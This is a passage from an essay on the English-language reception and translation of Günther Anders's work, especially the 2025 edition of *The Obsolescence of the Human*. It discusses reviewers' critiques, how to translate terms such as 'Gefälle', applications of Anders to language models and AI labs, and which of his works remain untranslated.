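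The issue also contains "Language and End Time", Müller's translation of three of the thirty-eight sections of an essay that Anders intended for a third volume of *The Obsolescence of the Human*. Anders asks whether any language could make people grasp a man-made apocalypse, and rejects both philosophical jargon and the supposedly objective language of nuclear scientists. The introduction to the translation points out that many people now dismiss the language of science in arguments about climate change for much worse reasons than his, a difficulty Anders did not face.

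In *Gunter Anders' Philosophy of Technology* (2022), Babich argues that Anders's writings on radio, television and film are useful for understanding streaming media. Her publisher advertised the book as the first comprehensive exploration of his work. Van Dijk's publisher had also advertised a first in 2000, so Anders was still almost as new a subject after two decades of English scholarship.

Two later texts returned to the catastrophes behind Anders's philosophy. In *Auschwitz and Hiroshima*, published in English in 2024, Traverso discusses a 1979 interview in which Anders named the four turning points of his life: the First World War, Hitler's rise to power, the genocide of the Jews and the atomic bomb. Traverso writes that Anders learned of the last two in 1945. Dawsey, however, writes that reports of the mass killing of Jews reached him in 1943 and were confirmed the next year. *Unworldliness*,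 an essay in the art journal e-flux, connects the catastrophes with Anders's early anthropology. It presents him as asking what kind of human being could have caused them and what that being's symptoms are.

All these writers had to translate the title of the main book themselves. Dawsey called it *The Antiquatedness of Humanity*, Marcuse *The Outdatedness of Human Beings*, and Schraube and Müller *The Obsolescence of Human Beings*. A newcomer could mistake these for different works. "Obsolescence" is the best of the three nouns because it describes products, and Anders complained that people had started to judge themselves as products.

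### Why the reception was so late

According to the editorial of *Utopia Inverted*, there were more than fifty book-length studies of Anders, and most of the scholarship was in German, French and Italian. The books in English were van Dijk's, the collection of essays, and Müller's, half of which was about the present, with Babich's following later.

Scholars most often explain this neglect by saying that Anders was not a professor. A post on the Hannah Arendt Center's site, *Martin Heidegger and Gunther Anders on Technology* (2019), complains that academics attend only to important names, and that even philosophers of technology such as Don Ihde never mention him. The omissions are real, but they don't explain the neglect. Anders was also partly an outsider by choice. According to Schraube, he turned down a chair at the Free University of Berlin because he needed to go to Hiroshima.

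Dries (2018), in *Günther Anders aktuell*, adds Anders's style as a reason for the delay. After 1945 Anders no longer wrote only for academics, and for a long time they did not know what to do with him. But Dries is describing universities in the German-speaking countries, where a first wave of research in the 1990s soon died down. His account may well explain the delay there, but not why English lagged so far behind German. Anders's cousin Walter Benjamin, moreover, became a standard author in American humanities departments even though he was an essayist without a university post.

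Marcuse guesses that Anders's unsparing pessimism may have put people off, but nobody has tested this. Anders recalled that Arendt, who was married to him, found his pessimism hard to bear, but her reaction doesn't show how the reading public responded. Dries thinks it is short-sighted to call Anders a pessimist, and quotes him as saying that the human ability to build machines is in itself something magnificent.

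The lack of translations is the only common explanation that is specific to English, and Fuchs relies on it. Dawsey partly blames Anders himself for the lack, because he was often hostile to the United States and reluctant to approve English versions of his work. Dawsey gives no example of a refusal, and Anders was willing to see the Theses and the Eatherly letters published in English. Still, he had little to lose by being difficult in the 1980s, when his German audience was growing fast. In 1987 he caused a scandal by arguing that violence was a legitimate defence against governments that endangered humanity with nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Dawsey reports that many people returned to his earlier books because of the row, and several German studies appeared within two years, but English readers had no such controversy and no translations of those books.

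Events after 2009 provide the best evidence that translation was important. A translation of one 1930s essay led Müller to start translating Anders, and Fuchs then based much of his argument about big data on Müller's English text.

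## The first volume in full, its reviewers, and what is still missing

### The Minnesota edition

Nine years after *Prometheanism*, Müller finished translating the rest of the 1956 volume. The University of Minnesota Press published *The Obsolescence of the Human* (Anders 2025) as a 384-page paperback just before Christmas, with the original subtitle, *On the Soul in the Age of the Second Industrial Revolution*. Müller edited the book with Christian Dries, who heads the Günther Anders research centre at the University of Freiburg. One bookseller lists it as "Volume 75", which must be a series number, since Anders published only two volumes of the work.

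English readers gain most from the essays on television and the bomb. They can now read all five parts of the television essay, of which *Dissent* had printed roughly one, and the whole essay on the bomb with its two appendices, "On the Plasticity of Feelings" and "Portrait of the Nihilist". The essay on shame is the least new, since Dawsey reports that Müller reused his own 2016 translation with minor modifications.

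In his preface, Müller writes that Anders's voice "speaks with an immediacy that requires no supplementary commentary". The edition nevertheless includes notes, a bibliography and an editors' postscript, "Scenes of Obsolescence", on occasional philosophy. Most newcomers will need this commentary. Dawsey warns that a new concept, such as "industrial Platonism" or "annihilism", appears every few pages.

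The edition also contains Anders's dedication to his father, William Stern, who had defended the idea of the person against psychologists who had no use for it. Anders credits him with giving him the notion of human dignity. Stern thought that scientists reduced people to things because their outlook was mistaken. Anders writes that his father learned only after the Nazis drove him out of Germany that human beings actually treat one another this way. The tribute is a little ironic. Webb writes in *Günther Anders (1902-1992)*, a profile for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, that the Sterns kept detailed developmental records of their children, and that Anders later suggested growing up under observation had taught him early what it was to be treated as an object.

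### Antiquiertheit and Gefälle

The German title is *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*. Pollman calls "antiquatedness" the more literal translation of *Antiquiertheit* but finds it unidiomatic in English. She thinks "obsolescence" suits the present, when people worry that AI will make their skills obsolete. But she also points out that *Antiquiertheit* is an old-fashioned word that Germans rarely use. An awkward English title would have been more faithful in that respect.

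"Obsolescence" also loses some of the original's reference to time, since a two-year-old phone can be obsolete without being antiquated. Pollman sees being out of step with time as the underlying theme that unites the book. Workers lag behind their machines, Beckett's tramps have dropped out of history, and since 1945 everyone has been living in a "grace period", with no open future to count on and no secure past. Anders calls this condition "historically supraliminal", so the word English readers met in the Theses was already in the 1956 book.

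However, "obsolescence" works better for the second volume. *Promethean Speculations*, one of a group of essays on Anders that the Political Theology Network published online in 2026, describes *Antiquiertheit* as a "magical word" that Anders attached to more and more things, including freedom, death, labour, and space and time. "The obsolescence of labour" is normal English, whereas "the antiquatedness of labour" is not. The essay also explains why the title is so strange. People call a thing obsolete when it no longer serves any human purpose, which makes human beings the measure of obsolescence, and Anders was calling that measure itself obsolete. "Antiquated" would hardly convey this, and Müller's choice seems right even though it loses the theme that interests Pollman.

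*Gefälle* is harder to translate. In everyday German it means the slope of a road or the drop of a river, and so a difference in level. Anders translated it as "fall" in 1948. Müller uses both "gradient" and "gap". "Gradient" is the preferred term in the March 2026 review in the American journal Public Discourse, while Webb prefers "gap", as Fuchs did in 2017. Pollman uses "discrepancy", the word that Schraube chose in *Torturing Things*.

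"Gap" is the plainest of the three, but it doesn't show which side is higher. "Gradient" does, and Anders always puts the power to make things at the top. "Gradient" also allows for degrees, which Anders needs because he holds that imagination, feeling and responsibility each have their own "holding capacity" and that some stretch further than others. But it sounds like something on a graph. "Discrepancy" seems the weakest choice because it suggests an error somebody could correct by checking the figures, though Pollman has some warrant for it, since Anders describes his chapters as variations on a "fundamental theme of discrepancy".

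Anders defines the term as a "growing asynchronicity between the human and the world of their own products", a definition that Robert Bellafiore of the Foundation for American Innovation quotes in the magazine Compact. Anders thus defines the book's central concept in terms of time, the theme that Müller's title plays down.

Two smaller translation choices make the book sound more recent than it is. Müller titles the third part of the television essay, *Die Nachricht*, "The Notification" rather than "The News" or "The Message", and most people now associate that word with their phones. For *Verbiederung*, the false familiarity that broadcasters create, he uses "cozification". RealClearBooks' *The Best Books of 2025* singles out this word and applies it to chatbots that flatter their users.

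### Capitalism and human nature

Dawsey reviewed the book for the American socialist magazine *Against the Current* in the autumn of 2026. He calls the translation superb and thinks socialists should read the book but also argue with it. Marx had declared the economy our fate, and Anders replies that technology is our fate today. Dawsey objects that this separates machines from the competition and pursuit of profit that shape them. If everyone suffers from the same Promethean gap, the conflict between workers and owners disappears from the analysis, and it becomes unclear who would resist the rule of machines. Dawsey also finds the timing suspicious, because Anders turned away from class analysis in the mid-1950s, just when capitalism was unexpectedly booming.

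Anders does address this in the book, writing that it would be "outright absurd" to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one, and that people's own products were transforming and liquidating them in the East as well as the West. The Soviet Union had abolished private ownership of its factories and still built a hydrogen bomb. Anders therefore thought critics should look at the products themselves, whoever owned the factory.

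This argument is strong when applied to the bomb, which would kill both classes, but weaker when applied to television. Anders traces the mass hermit to the manufacturer's wish to sell every household its own set, which is a profit motive. He separates technology from capitalism more in his general statements than in his examples.

He has less to say about resistance. Many Marxists thought workers learned solidarity in the factory. Anders calls the workplace "the birthplace of the conformist" and describes what happens there as *Gleichschaltung*, the Nazis' term for bringing German institutions into line. If Anders is right, Dawsey cannot look to the working class for an answer to his question, and the 1956 volume names no other group. In practice Anders turned to the anti-nuclear movement, which recruited people as possible victims rather than as workers. But that movement was about one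 product, and it is hard to see who would join a similar movement about television.

The reviewer for Public Discourse, who writes as a Christian, calls the book "dazzling" and agrees with Anders that moral imagination has fallen behind technical power, but thinks Anders overstates his case. For instance, Anders treats women who wear makeup as having turned themselves into commodities. The reviewer objects that a woman may simply want to look attractive to someone she loves. This is a fair criticism of the example, although Anders's theory of shame does not require that anyone be for sale. On that theory, a woman wearing makeup would be trying to give her face the finish of a manufactured thing, whoever was meant to see it.

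The reviewer objects mainly to Anders's remedy, which is for people to expand their moral imagination. For Anders this is largely a matter of feeling, and the reviewer finds appeals to feeling "simply too vague". The Romantics made similar appeals, but they believed in a human nature that art could recover. Anders asserts that nobody can describe the right result in advance and that the attempt is what counts, which the reviewer considers closer to a sheer act of will. The reviewer argues that without an account of what human beings are and what they are for, Anders cannot judge whether an invention improves or damages human life, and concludes that only Christian metaphysics can supply that account.

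Anders did have an account of human beings. His early anthropology denied that they have a fixed nature. *Promethean Speculations* retells a creation myth from early drafts of his novel *The Molussian Catacomb*. The gods, whom he calls "world bakers", have finished the world and grown bored with creatures that all follow their purpose, so they add one more, kneaded but not baked. This creature finds itself superfluous in a world that was complete without it, and it wants to "take revenge on the world" by making everything in it depend on human purposes. In the early 1940s, Anders planned a text on the "unfinishedness of the human" but never completed it. The idea survives in the 1956 volume, where he writes that "artificiality is the nature of human beings" (quoted in RealClearBooks).

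This makes the reviewer's question harder to answer. If human beings were never finished, it is not obvious why they should object when engineers offer to finish them. Anders could answer that an unfinished creature is free to decide what to become, and that T. gives up this freedom when he lets the machines set the standard. With this criterion of sorts, Anders could condemn the air force instructor who called the human being a faulty construction, and he would not need to appeal to a divine plan. But it is little help in judging a person who thinks the matter over and freely chooses to be more like a machine. The dignity that Anders learned from his father might rule out that choice, but in the dedication he presents this dignity as an inheritance and does not argue for it.

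Anders refuses to let metaphysics settle such questions. In a line that Bellafiore quotes, he writes that the final word "does not belong to the metaphysician, but solely to the friend of humankind". A friend can act without first proving that humanity deserves to exist, and waiting for the proof might take too long. This is a reasonable reply to the threat of extinction, but it is less useful for deciding about makeup or artificial wombs, where the friends of humankind disagree.

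A better answer to the charge of vagueness starts from a point in Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents*, which notes that Anders called for new spiritual exercises, like those that Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, devised for his own time. People who begin an exercise often cannot describe what they will feel at the end of it, so the indescribable result is less of a problem than the review suggests. But Anders mostly explains why somebody should write detailed instructions like the ones Ignatius gave.

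### Prophecy and language models

Political Theology Network's *Günther Anders as Prophet*, from the same group of essays, defends Anders's whole way of writing. It agrees with the academic philosophers who thought in 1956 that he lacked precision, but argues that a prophet does not need it. On this account, prophets sense that something is wrong with the whole before anyone can analyse the parts, and their contemporaries dismiss them as alarmists and recognise them only later.

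This defence proves too little, because people also dismiss false prophets as alarmists. Nor did Anders want to be vindicated. He later retold the story of Noah, whose warning of the flood does not reach the crowd, and he campaigned against the bomb so that his own warning would turn out false. In his introduction, he justifies exaggeration more modestly by comparing it to a microscope. There he at least invites readers to look at the object for themselves rather than trust a prophet's intuition.

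The essay is more interesting on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The contributor sees a phantom turning into a matrix, or mould, in how people talk about intelligence. People describe a language model as remembering and reasoning, then treat it as the standard, and finally find their own slow, fleshy brains inadequate. The essay compares this with the intelligence test, which came to define the intelligence it was supposed to measure. It does not mention that Anders dedicated the book to the psychologist best known for the IQ.

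The comparison stretches Anders's terms. His phantoms were broadcasts of particular events, which a language model does not deliver. His idea of the matrix fits better, for instance when people start to write in whatever style a model handles well. The essay also weakens its own case by noting that people have always compared the mind to the latest device, from the wax tablet to Freud's steam engine. If so, the habit cannot by itself explain what Anders thought was new. His distinctive claim was that people had become ashamed of not being machines, and they do not seem to have felt such shame when they compared the mind to a wax tablet.

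The contributor puts "think" in quotation marks and treats the machines' superiority as a story that people tell themselves. But the machines at the exhibition were more exact than T.'s hands, and Anders argued that T. drew the wrong conclusion from this true observation. His argument therefore does not depend on doubting the machines' superiority, and it does not become weaker as they improve.

A second example in the essay is closer to Anders's concerns. Advocates of autonomous weapons argue that a machine programmed with the law of armed conflict would never commit a massacre like the one at My Lai in 1968, where American soldiers killed Vietnamese villagers. In response, the contributor cites Hugh Thompson, the pilot who landed his helicopter between the soldiers and the villagers. A machine might not have taken part in the killing, but nobody knows whether it would have intervened. Most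 soldiers at My Lai did not intervene either, which is a fair objection, but the case still shows what is lost when people reduce morality to what a programmer can write down. Anders made the same complaint about the computer that calculated whether to go on fighting in Korea.

Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism*, published in August 2026, takes up that complaint and quotes Anders on machines that "whirr and hum and assume responsibility" while people stand by and wash their hands. It connects this with *Wir Eichmannsöhne* ("We, Sons of Eichmann"), his 1964 open letter to Adolf Eichmann's son Klaus, in which Anders argues that the whole world is turning into a machine and that people who become parts of it stop seeing what it does. The article describes a similar expansion in the AI industry, which takes in energy, water and personal data and makes staying out of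 it increasingly inconvenient. The letter also bears on Dawsey's objection. In it Anders blames powerful people who have an interest in keeping everyone else in the dark, so at least in 1964 he did not think that technology ruled by itself.

Bellafiore applies the Promethean gap to the laboratories that build AI. Their employees warn that the technology may destroy humanity and go on building it, which he thinks would not have surprised Anders. But they hardly suffer from apocalypse blindness, since they talk about the danger constantly. Anders would probably say that they know about the danger without feeling it, and he did list a separate gap between knowledge and conscience. However, if both silence and loud warnings count as signs of blindness, anyone can be called blind.

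Bellafiore's reading of Promethean shame is more original. He suggests that people who hope to merge with machines are trying to cure their shame, but the ever more powerful machines they build make them feel smaller until they can join them. Anders had already noticed a similar attitude in the "human engineer" of the 1950s, which he called "arrogant self-degradation". Bellafiore points out that the people Anders described could do nothing about having been born. Their successors expect to be able to change what they were born with, so shame may give them a reason to invest in doing so.

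### What English readers still lack

Even with the new book, the Political Theology Network estimates that only a small fraction of Anders's writing exists in English. The largest gap is volume 2. Dawsey notes that Anders went on to write about biotechnology, surveillance devices and space flight. Readers who apply him to AI would also want what he wrote about computers in 1980, such as his remark that a computer can produce more data in one second than a thousand people could use in a thousand hours.

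Apart from Müller's "The Obsolescence of Privacy", English readers have only an unofficial version of volume 2, hosted by Libcom, a libertarian communist website. Libcom also hosts an unofficial version of the television essay, which was translated from a Spanish translation, and volume 2 was probably translated the same way. Such versions are good enough for finding out what Anders discusses, but they are a poor basis for an argument about *Gefälle*, since the English depends on a Spanish translator's interpretation of the word. Minnesota's description of volume 1 does not announce a second volume.

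Some of the other books would change the picture of Anders as a man who wrote about machines. His Vietnam writings belong to the history of the student left. *Günther Anders und die 68er-Bewegung* (Dries, 2019) starts from a pamphlet published a year before the student movement reached its height, in a series edited by the activist Bernward Vesper. The diaries are equally important, because Anders took the scene with T. from one of them. e-flux cites a 2021 article by Müller on Anders's 1941 California diary.

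In the table, "no edition known" refers to complete books. Extracts may exist, since much of Anders's work appeared in English in journals that few people read.

| Work | What it is | State in English, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *The Obsolescence of the Human*, volume 2 (1980) | Essays on technology and the obsolescence of work, privacy, history and much else | One essay in Müller's translation; otherwise the unofficial Libcom version |
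| *The Molussian Catacomb* (1992) | Anti-fascist novel begun in the early 1930s | No edition known |
| *Wir Eichmannsöhne* (1964) | Open letter to Klaus Eichmann | No standard edition known; Political Theology Network's contributor made new translations of the passages quoted |
| *Der Mann auf der Brücke* (1959) and *Die Schrift an der Wand* (1967) | Diaries, the first from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the second ending with a journey from Auschwitz to his birthplace, Breslau | No edition known |
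| *Visit Beautiful Vietnam* (1968) | Polemic against the war, in German despite its title | No edition known; "Vietnam Parables" appeared in 1967 |
| *Der Blick vom Mond* (1970) | Reflections on space flight | No edition known |
| Letters | Correspondence with Arendt (2016) and with Adorno, Herbert Marcuse and others (2022) | Only the Eatherly letters as a book |
| *Musikphilosophische Schriften* (2017) | Writings on music, including the thesis that ended his hopes at Frankfurt | No edition known |

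Not all of Anders's work is available to German readers either. His papers are in the literary archive of the Austrian National Library in Vienna. Dries (2024) says in *Nachgefragt bei der Günther-Anders-Forschungsstelle*, an interview for the opening of the Freiburg centre, that much research remains to be done, in the archive and outside it.
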